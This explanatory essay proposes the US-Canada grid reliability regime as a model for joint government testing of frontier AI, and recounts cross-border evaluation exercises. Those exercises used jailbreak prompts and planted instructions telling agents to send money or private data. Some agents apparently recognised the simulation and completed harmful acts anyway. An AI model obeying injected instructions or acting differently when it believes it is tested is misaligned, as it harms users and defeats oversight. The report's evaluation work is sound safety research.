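# The US-Canada Electric Reliability Regime as a Template for Joint Testing of Frontier AI

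## The shared grid, the 2003 blackout and the body that followed

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a private non-profit body that writes mandatory operating and cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage electricity grid of the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico. It also oversees the audits and penalties that enforce them. The standards bind American companies only once a US federal agency approves them, and Canadian companies only once authorities there adopt them under Canadian law. The regime took this form between 2005 and 2007, after the largest blackout in North American history. It could serve as a template for governments that want to test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models together while each keeps control within its own territory.

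### Why a fault crosses borders

A grid carries power from generating stations over high-voltage lines to the places that use it, where transformers lower the voltage for local delivery. North America's grids cross national borders. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), from a joint inquiry by the two governments, describes three largely separate networks, or interconnections. The eastern one covers the eastern two-thirds of the continental United States and Canada from Saskatchewan to the Maritime Provinces. The western one covers Alberta, British Columbia, the western third of the United States and part of Baja California, and the third covers most of Texas. In 2015, 34 active transmission lines crossed the U.S.-Canada border, according to *After the Blackout* (2015), a paper from Canada's Energy and Mines Ministers' Conference.

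All generators in an interconnection run in step at or very near 60 cycles a second, and supply must match demand from moment to moment because the network stores almost no electricity. Operators cannot steer alternating current as a valve steers gas, because it spreads over every available path in inverse proportion to each path's impedance (its total opposition to the current). When one line drops out, its load immediately shifts to the others, regardless of who owns them or which country they are in. Utilities therefore run the system so that it can keep working after losing its most important line or generator, which engineers call the N-1 criterion. In 2003, NERC's policy gave operators 30 minutes after such a loss to prepare the system for another.

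A cascade begins when parts of the grid fail faster than operators can readjust, and the relays that protect each line can then make it worse. A typical relay measures the voltage V and the current I at the end of a line and calculates the apparent impedance, Z = V/I. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z falls and the relay disconnects the line. But a sound line that has taken on too much load from its neighbours can also show low voltage and high current, and the relay cannot distinguish this from a short circuit. It disconnects the working line, which pushes more load onto the lines that remain. Once a cascade is under way, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, no human intervention can stop it.

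American law calls the part of the network where such failures spread the bulk power system. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* covers the facilities and control systems necessary to operate an interconnected transmission network, and the energy from power stations needed to keep that network reliable. It excludes local distribution, so NERC's remit may well cover a tree branch touching a 345-kilovolt line, but not one that brings down the wire to a single street.

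### Peer pressure, 1965 to 2003

The first major cross-border blackout started in Canada. On 9 November 1965 a relay opened one of five lines carrying power north from an Ontario generating plant towards Toronto, because the load had passed a limit the operators did not know about. The other four lines tripped within 2.5 seconds. The resulting surges blacked out nearly all of New York, Connecticut, Massachusetts and Rhode Island, along with much of Ontario. Thirty million people lost power, some of them for 13 hours.

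*Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) recounts that an informal committee of power companies had been writing voluntary operating guides since 1962, before the blackout. Afterwards the federal regulator of the day recommended a more permanent arrangement, and in 1968 the industry formed the National Electric Reliability Council, which later put "North American" in its name. The council wrote reliability criteria and reviewed whether companies followed them, but it could not enforce them. It relied on peer pressure and on each company's self-interest in having its neighbours run their lines properly.

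That reason weakened in the 1990s, when governments opened wholesale electricity to competition. Neighbouring utilities became rivals, and money spent on reliability brought in no extra revenue. More companies used the lines, some with little experience of running an interconnected system. In July 1997 a task force that advised the US Department of Energy proposed that Congress clarify federal authority over a self-regulating reliability organization. In December a panel that NERC itself had appointed came to much the same conclusion, recommending that the council become a body that could enforce mandatory standards, with independent governance and government oversight. The panel wanted to keep the industry's engineers involved because they knew how the system worked. Its model was the self-regulatory organization in American finance, a body such as a stock exchange that writes and enforces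 rules for its own industry and is supervised by a government agency.

NERC's board approved draft legislation along these lines in February 1999. Its supporters ranged from public power companies to Enron, and several bills in Congress included the text, but none passed. Disputes over regional arrangements and the balance between state and federal power had already made the wording hard to agree on.

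### 14 August 2003

The second great blackout started in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. The afternoon was warm but not unusually so. The task force's modelling later showed that at 15:05 FirstEnergy's part of the system could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. This rules out the heat, the heavy power flows and the generators that were out of service as direct causes.

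The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working shortly after 14:14. The company's computer staff were working on server failures but did not tell the operators, who took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. From 15:05 onwards, three 345-kilovolt lines failed in turn because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. Neighbouring organisations telephoned to report lost lines, but the operators discounted these reports because they did not match their screens. No dispatcher realised that the alarms had failed until 15:42.

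At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, the last 345-kilovolt route from south-eastern Ohio into the north. The line was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage, and the relay responded as if to a short circuit, although the line had touched nothing. As more lines disconnected, power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit flowed the long way round Lake Erie, from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Michigan. Relays then cut that route between Pennsylvania and New York, which left the north-eastern United States and eastern Ontario as an electrical island with too little generation to meet its demand. By 16:13 at least 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Most of Québec kept its supply, because its links to its neighbours run on direct current and pass on such disturbances less readily.

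The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of load and affected about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. Parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the American cost run from $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada's gross domestic product fell by 0.7 per cent that August. The Energy and Mines Ministers' Conference noted that Ontario had made reliability standards mandatory in 2002, before anywhere else on the continent. Those standards did not protect the province from a company in Ohio that had no legal duty to follow any.

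### What the joint task force found

The day after the blackout, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Jean Chrétien set up a joint task force chaired by the US energy secretary and Canada's natural resources minister. Investigators from NERC found seven violations of its policies. FirstEnergy committed four, including failing to restore its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line and failing to warn its neighbours. The two regional coordinators responsible for monitoring the area committed the other three. One was working from out-of-date data and failed to pass on a warning, and the two had no agreed procedure for a problem near their common boundary. NERC had no power to penalise any of them. Before the blackout, companies that did badly in its audits did not have to fix the problems.

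The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that NERC had "no structural independence from the industry it represents" and no authority to write strong standards or enforce them. It blamed these limits rather than poor work by NERC's staff. Utilities and other companies paid dues to ten regional councils, which passed on enough to cover NERC's budget of about $13 million a year, so NERC depended on what the companies it oversaw chose to pay. Its members also drafted the rules and voted on them. The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was that governments make the standards mandatory, with penalties. The task force also wanted a surcharge on transmission rates to replace the dues, and standards that were identical or at least compatible on both sides of the border.

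The task force said only that clear and mandatory standards "might have averted" the start of the blackout, and its caution seems right. NERC had no specific standard on tree-trimming, and several of the policies that companies broke were vague enough to dispute. The threat of a fine would not have helped operators who did not know that their alarms had failed. Any benefit from penalties would have come in the preceding months, when FirstEnergy was deciding how much to spend on planning studies, training and tree crews.

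Earlier blackouts provide better evidence for making reliability rules mandatory. On 10 August 1996 lines in the north-west sagged into untrimmed trees, operators did not realise how vulnerable the system had become, and 7.5 million people lost power. Investigators of this and other earlier blackouts had recommended better tree-cutting, displays and training, but after thirty-five years of voluntary follow-up the same weaknesses turned up again in Ohio in 2003. Some people who commented on the inquiry instead blamed competition for loading the lines with power flows they were never meant to carry. The task force thought that question deserved its own study, but held that if companies had obeyed the existing rules, they would have prevented the disturbance or kept it inside FirstEnergy's territory.

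### Section 215 and the chain of authority

The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one Electric Reliability Organization to write and enforce standards for the bulk power system, and requires every user, owner and operator of that system to comply. According to First and Faugust, who are lawyers at FERC, Congress took the section almost word for word from NERC's own 1990s draft.

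The certification criteria in the U.S. Code address the task force's complaints fairly directly. The organization must have rules that make it independent of the companies it oversees while giving them a fair say in choosing its directors. It must spread its costs equitably among the end users of electricity. It also needs fair procedures for penalties, public notice and comment on new standards, and a plan to seek recognition in Canada and Mexico. Neither the organization nor FERC can use the section to order anyone to build a power station or transmission line, and the organization is not an agency of the US government.

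FERC certified NERC in July 2006, at about the time the last word of NERC's name changed from Council to Corporation. NERC submitted 107 standards for approval. FERC accepted 83 as the first set, and these became binding in the United States in 2007.

FERC stands at the top of the American side of the regime. It approves NERC's standards or sends them back, approves its budget and rules, and can review its penalties. NERC writes the standards and oversees their enforcement, but hands most of the daily work to regional bodies under agreements that FERC must also approve. There were eight of these Regional Entities at first, and two have since dissolved. FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*, which the agency updated in August 2026, lists the remaining six:

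- Midwest Reliability Organization
- Northeast Power Coordinating Council
- ReliabilityFirst Corporation
- SERC Reliability Corporation
- Texas Reliability Entity
- Western Electricity Coordinating Council

The Midwest, Northeast and Western Regional Entities have Canadian utilities among their members. Regional Entities audit the companies in their area, make spot checks and receive companies' reports of their own violations. The lowest tier consists of registered entities, the companies and public bodies that NERC has listed as bound by one or more standards. Their number was between 1,200 and 1,400 for most of the regime's history, but it recently passed 1,800 after FERC pressed NERC to add the owners and operators of more wind and solar plants.

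Canada's authorities are FERC's counterparts, and FERC has no power over them. The provinces are mainly responsible for reliability, and most have recognised NERC by various legal routes. A federal regulator oversees the lines that cross the international border. In the early years, a joint oversight group of Canadian and American officials kept the two sides working together, and in 2005 it agreed on principles for a reliability organization that could work in both countries. Canadians also sit on NERC's board, and in 2015 they held three of its eleven seats, including the chair.

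### Testing AI for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do serious harm or help a person do it. An evaluator might have a model try to break into a practice computer network, or check whether its answers would be of real use to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The models that matter most come from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems. People in one country can use a model that a company trained and tested in another, so their government has a stake in how well it was tested, much as Ontario had a stake in whether an Ohio utility trimmed the trees near its power lines. Several governments now have institutes that test advanced AI, and some of these have begun to run tests together. The question is which parts of the grid regime could serve a standing body that tests AI models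 for two or more countries, and which parts work only because the countries share the same wires.

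## How frontier AI is tested across borders today

Most cross-border AI testing goes through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government institutes. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes the institutes as technical organisations, and the network has no authority over any company.

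Several of the names have since changed. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a sharper focus on the science of measurement. Britain's AI Safety Institute had already become the AI Security Institute. The American institute, also originally called the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

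### Three joint exercises

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B. Its developer, Meta, had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone with enough computing power could run it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One tested school arithmetic, another tested reading comprehension and included questions whose answers were not in the text, and the last covered fourteen languages. The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but used them to find out whether three teams could test one model and get the same score.

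At first the three teams' scores did not match. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. Yet on the arithmetic problems the Americans recorded 96.4 per cent and Singapore 89.9. The teams exchanged code and logs and found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, and the British figure was 94.8. If a legal duty had applied to any model scoring above 93 per cent, the same model would have triggered it in Washington and London but not in Singapore, based on Singapore's original score.

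The reading test produced a wider gap that no correction could close. The teams scored it by F1, a measure that combines precision P (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall R (how much of the right answer it gives):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The American team got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. All three scores are valid, since each measures the model with a different amount of help. For a dangerous capability, the highest score is arguably the relevant one, because a determined attacker would also refine the instructions. The institutes concluded that testers should agree on their methods and write them down before they start.

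Only the American institute ran the language benchmark. The model did better in English than in any other language, and much better than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the testers gave it examples of reasoning in English whatever the language of the question, which may have lowered some of the other scores. The institutes concluded that they needed native speakers, and included them in the second exercise.

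That exercise asked whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also does so in Korean or Kiswahili. According to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, which was published on 10 February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The English set contained 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). The institutes translated these into nine languages, though not every prompt into every language, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the main tests on Moonshot, its own testing platform. Another AI model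 graded the answers, and people at each institute then graded those in one to three languages.

The human graders accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Scores in other languages were usually slightly below the English scores and within about 10 to 15 per cent of them. The models were weakest on jailbreaking, where at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

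The automated grader was less reliable outside English. It disagreed with the human graders on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. They disagreed most often when the model opened with a warning but then supplied the harmful content, and the grader passed the answer because of the warning. Nearly all the published results came from a single run in each language, although trial repeats in English and Japanese were fairly consistent.

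Canada's team ran into a legal problem. It had translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to tempt the models into infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt was meaningless there, though it was a fair test in some other countries. This problem would arise less often in joint tests of cyberattack skills, because breaking into a computer takes the same steps everywhere, but it would still arise wherever a test depends on what the law allows.

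*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) also criticises the division of labour, classing Kenya's part in the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but they did not choose the models or define the measures, and the records show no right to repeat the tests. The criticism seems fair but incomplete. Australia and Japan reran part of the exercise themselves, and since both models were open to download, Kenya was probably held back less by lack of permission than by lack of computing power. If a model were unreleased, a country in Kenya's position could not download it to repeat the tests.

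The network published its third exercise at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, and the full report followed in January 2026. The exercise dealt with agents, which are models that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as e-mail, web search or a command line. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work, one on fraud and leaks of private information and one on cyberattack.

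Singapore led the fraud and leakage strand. It tested a large closed model and a smaller open one on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that the agents could not cause harm. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent came across contained a planted instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. Still others left out information the agent needed, so a careful agent would stop and ask. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, France supplied others and tried a different grading method, and South Korea varied the models' size and settings. Three countries checked Singapore's grading of the English results.

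The large model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. These figures mix safety with competence, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not work its tools on a task that needed clarification. They are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier chat tests, where the best scores in some categories had reached about 99 per cent. Incompetence can also make a model look safer than it is. On tasks involving private information, the smaller model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team found that it was often too clumsy in Farsi to carry out the harmful instructions. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it, so a pass from a weak model is poor evidence that its successor will be safe.

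Automated graders did worse here than in the chat tests. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, puts average disagreement with human graders at about 23 per cent for one automated grader and 28 per cent for the other. The automated graders were usually too lenient. In at least seven of the English runs, the agent seemed to realise it was in a simulation, and some agents went ahead with the harmful act while warning against doing it in the real world. That makes it hard to know how they would behave outside the test.

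The cyber strand came closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Britain led it. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests, along with Britain and Australia. They gave two openly released models 79 tasks from the InterCode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden string of text by solving a security puzzle, such as breaking a weak code. An agent normally got ten attempts and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) in each. The teams then varied one setting at a time to see how much the results changed.

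The choice of benchmark made the most difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token budget brought almost no extra successes. Repeating the tasks did matter. One model solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so a tester who tried each task once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about more than half of them. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

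Faults in the test environment may have hidden some of what the models could do. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one task gave the name of the file to open as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, and that mistake alone ruined four attempts out of ten. Stronger models might have worked around it, but errors like this make a model look less capable than it is, which is more dangerous in a safety test than making it look more capable.

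Seah and colleagues also make an error on the point they were studying. Their statistical analysis shows that Model E did worse as testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Their list of key findings attributes the decline to Model F, and the British institute's summary repeats this. The underlying charts support the analysis. The error is small, but a regulator that relied on the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

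### The American role and the first common guidance

The United States is not among the nine participants named in the second exercise or the third, but the cyber strand used a version of Cybench, and accompanying agents, that the American institute had written and published. The country also stayed in the network and hosted its December 2025 meeting in San Diego. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute's parent agency, says that American participation is meant to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

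The United States now influences cross-border testing mainly through written guidance. The San Diego meeting led to a short list of agreed principles, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Under these principles, testers should decide what they are measuring before they begin, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. The members did not agree on how much testers should publish when they measure a capability that could cause harm. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian AI Safety Institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for material such as test questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

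In July 2026 the network completed its first common guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on a draft by NIST. It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full ability and checking automated grades against human ones. It does not cover agent tests, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of whether a model helps people do things they could not do otherwise. A government worried about biological weapons or cyberattack would want all three, and running these harder tests would be the main purpose of a joint body. The network's members have no common method for them yet, though the network plans to turn to agents next.

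### Access to unreleased models

The joint exercises focused on testing methods and were not meant to examine unreleased frontier models. Institutes get access to those models through separate arrangements with developers, and the American institute has the widest access. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

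By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure what a model is able to do even when the public version might refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let experts from other parts of the government take part. This is useful for the United States but awkward for a joint body, since foreign colleagues may not be able to see some of the results.

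A 2026 presidential order added another route for testing. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers may give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, but the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch. The administration finished the detailed framework in August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes it as a request for previews of powerful models, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, says the tests cover hacking. A month later, the administration had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. NERC standards, by contrast, are public, so utilities can read them before an audit.

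The White House has had more influence than a voluntary scheme suggests. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report that officials at the institute, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Foreign governments that rely on the institute's findings would want to know whether they receive them unaltered.

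Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, by arrangement with the developers. This access broke down in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until it had reviewed them itself. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, gives a more practical motive, which is that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

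By 11 October the administration had reversed itself, and American developers could again give Britain early access, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But the British institute had no legal claim to press in the meantime. The developers, the models and most of the computers are in the United States, so Washington can cut off another country's testing with a request. This is nearly the reverse of the grid regime, where FERC has no authority in Canada.

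In late 2024 the American and British institutes both tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. They published joint reports after the companies had released the models. For Claude, they ran separate but complementary tests on biology, cyberattack, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. These two rounds of testing are the nearest precedent for what a joint body would do. They depended on two willing companies and two governments on good terms, and neither included Canada.

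The Canadian AI Safety Institute has much less publicly documented work on unreleased models. In the network's exercises, it translated prompts, graded answers and analysed transcripts, none of which required early access to a frontier model. In a joint body with the United States, Canada would start with trained staff and experience of common methods, but far less experience of the unreleased models that matter most.

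### The Paris Call

The newest international commitment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

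The promise to share alerts could still be useful, because a standing channel between governments and developers would fill the kind of gap that the 2003 blackout exposed between neighbouring grid coordinators. The promise of testing is much weaker. The words "where appropriate" leave open who decides, so a developer can keep its promise and still refuse a particular test.

### What the laws require

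California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law written for frontier developers. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

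New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It also requires a published safety framework, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has already opened registration for the developers the act covers.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and goes further on outside checks. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These are the closest American parallel to the audits by NERC's Regional Entities, although they review a company's conduct rather than test its model.

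None of these state laws gives a government institute the right to test a model. California's comes closest, but only indirectly. If a developer's framework says that it will test for help with biological weapons before each release, skipping the test breaks the law. But the developer writes the framework, so it can limit its obligations by promising less. It is as if FirstEnergy had been free to set its own tree-trimming rule and could be fined only for breaking that rule.

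Of these arrangements, only the EU AI Act lets a public authority compel a test of a frontier model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and must report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports of between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm. According to the NAAIMES guidance, the code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, which the network's exercises showed to be difficult.

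Article 92 of the Act also allows the EU's AI Office to evaluate a model itself, or to appoint independent experts to do so, when the company's documents are not enough to show whether it has complied or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

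One office can order a test on behalf of 27 countries because those countries share a legislature and a court. The United States and Canada share neither, so NERC had to find another way to bind companies in both. The European power also has a limit that matters for dangerous-capability evaluations, because the Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the European market. It is much less clear that the office could demand a model before its developer releases it there.

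## How a reliability standard is written and approved

The same reliability standard can bind companies in the United States and Canada partly because neither government writes it. Industry experts draft the text, companies and other interested parties vote on it, and NERC's board adopts it before it goes to the regulators.

### From request to ballot

Anyone may ask NERC to create or change a standard. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a paper from a panel that reviewed the process, says that a request for a new standard should include a technical justification covering the standard's benefits, costs and alternatives. The request goes to the Standards Committee, whose members represent the different parts of the industry. The committee can accept it, send it back for more work, reject it for good cause or wait for further study. If it accepts the request, the committee invites public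 comment for 30 days and appoints a drafting team.

The team consists of volunteers, mostly engineers and compliance staff from power companies in both countries, and NERC staff support them. The team revises the request in response to the comments. Once the committee authorises drafting, the team writes the standard, a timetable for bringing it into force and an explanation of the technical reasoning.

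NERC then publishes the draft for at least 45 days of comment. In the first 30 days, anyone on NERC's standing list of eligible voters, the Registered Ballot Body, can join the pool of voters for that standard. The pool votes in the last ten days, and at least 75 per cent of its members must respond. Companies that miss the sign-up period normally cannot vote on later drafts, even if the project's scope has since changed.

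Voters are divided into ten segments. Six cover the electricity business: transmission owners, regional grid operators, utilities that serve customers, utilities that depend on other companies' lines, generators, and brokers and marketers. The other four are large customers, small customers, government bodies and regional reliability organisations. A company and its affiliates together get one vote in each segment where they qualify, so a group that owns transmission lines and power stations and supplies households can vote in three.

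NERC counts votes by segment. The approval score is

A = Σ(w × p) / Σw

where p is the share of yes votes in a segment and w is the segment's weight. A segment with ten or more votes has a weight of 1, and a smaller one gets 0.1 for each vote. Abstentions do not count, and neither do no votes without a written comment. A standard needs a score of at least two-thirds.

Suppose 40 of 60 transmission owners vote yes, along with 20 of 50 generators and all five large customers. The weights are 1, 1 and 0.5, so the score is (0.667 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 2.5, or 62.7 per cent, and the draft fails. The five customers are about 4 per cent of the voters but hold a fifth of the weight. This method is meant to stop any one interest from defeating a standard and any two from dominating the vote. But four of the ten segments have never had enough members to reach full weight, and the two customer segments are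 chronically short of voters. As a result, the power companies have more influence than intended.

If a draft fails, the team usually revises it and holds another round of comment and voting, as many times as it takes. If a draft passes, the team answers the last comments and holds a final ballot, in which earlier votes stand unless voters change them. NERC's board then decides whether to adopt the standard and file it with FERC and the Canadian authorities.

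### The parts of a standard

CIP-014-4, a standard on physical attacks against substations, shows how NERC sets out these documents. CIP is the Critical Infrastructure Protection family of standards, 014 is the number within the family and 4 is the version. A section on applicability identifies who must comply, in this case owners of certain transmission substations. The numbered requirements come next. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) summarises R1 to R5, which cover the assessment of risk:

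- R1: at least every 36 months, identify the substations that need a risk assessment.
- R2: identify other substations close to them.
- R3: have a method, with criteria, for judging whether the loss of a substation could make the grid unstable or start a cascade.
- R4: agree with any co-owners who is responsible for what.
- R5: carry out the assessment at least every 36 months.

Each requirement has a measure, which describes the evidence that would show an auditor the owner has complied, such as a dated study. Each requirement also has a violation risk factor (lower, medium or high), which grades how much a breach could endanger the grid. Severity levels grade how far the owner fell short, so finishing an assessment slightly late is treated as less severe than never doing one. Both grades help determine the fine.

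The pool's vote is binding only on the requirements and the timetable. NERC takes a non-binding poll on the risk factors and severity levels used to set penalties. Companies can therefore vote down a requirement, but they cannot approve it and then vote to keep the penalties for violating it low.

### FERC's powers

Section 215 allows FERC to approve a standard if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. If FERC rejects any part of a standard, it must remand the whole standard to NERC and cannot rewrite the text. It can also order NERC to produce a standard on a specific problem and set a deadline.

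FERC seldom remands a standard. First and Faugust count three standards, three interpretations and one definition that it remanded in the regime's first two decades. More often, FERC approves a standard and orders changes to it, so that an imperfect rule is in force while NERC improves it. FERC did this with 56 of the first 83 standards, and by March 2016 it had issued 819 directives on standards.

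A recent example is CIP-015-1, which requires companies to watch for intruders inside their control networks. In June 2025 FERC approved the standard but found that it left out some of the systems that control access to those networks. It gave NERC until 1 September 2026 to submit a version that covered them. NERC had to ask what FERC meant by a key term in its order, and FERC answered in August. Such confusion is a drawback of having one body identify a problem and another write the solution, but here it caused a delay of only about a month.

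NERC may respond to a FERC directive with a different solution if it shows that its solution is equally effective. FERC therefore decides which problems NERC must solve and by when, while NERC controls the wording. This also helps Canada, because its regulators receive a text written by a body with Canadian participants rather than one dictated by a US agency. A remand can still affect both countries, and FERC's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) include a section on coordinating remands internationally.

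The ballot soon became an obstacle to FERC's power to order a standard. NERC had expected most standards to take 12 months and complicated ones 15, but the average was 21.7 months. After three years, NERC had dealt with only about 15 per cent of FERC's directives on the first set of standards. In one project, voters had indefinitely blocked a change FERC had ordered. In March 2010, FERC told NERC to change its rules so that a ballot could not block a response to a directive.

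NERC and several trade associations objected that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards and ignoring NERC's expertise. FERC replied that NERC had to respond but could choose how. FERC had the better argument, because a power to order a standard has little effect if the companies that must obey the standard can vote it down.

NERC complied by adding section 321 to its rules. If the normal process does not produce a standard that meets a FERC directive, the board can send the draft back with instructions, or have the Standards Committee or NERC's managers prepare one that complies. The board can also hold a technical conference and then a new vote, in which 60 per cent approval is enough. The hypothetical draft that scored 62.7 per cent would pass this vote.

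### The 2023 changes and the inverter standard

The board did not use section 321 for more than a decade. In 2023 NERC added section 322, which lets the board order a standard without waiting for a FERC directive. NERC also gave up its accreditation by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI accredits American organisations that write standards, most of them voluntary, and requires them to use open, consensus-based procedures. FERC had accepted an ANSI-style process in 2006 but worried about how long it would take, and the board's special powers did not fit ANSI's rules.

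NERC nevertheless kept most of the ANSI voting method. It shortened some of the later comment periods and let drafting teams skip the final ballot if a draft had already received at least 85 per cent approval and needed no further changes. NERC's staff found that these changes saved only a modest amount of time. An attempt to speed up comments on requests that technical committees had already examined backfired, and more of those requests went through the longer procedure than before.

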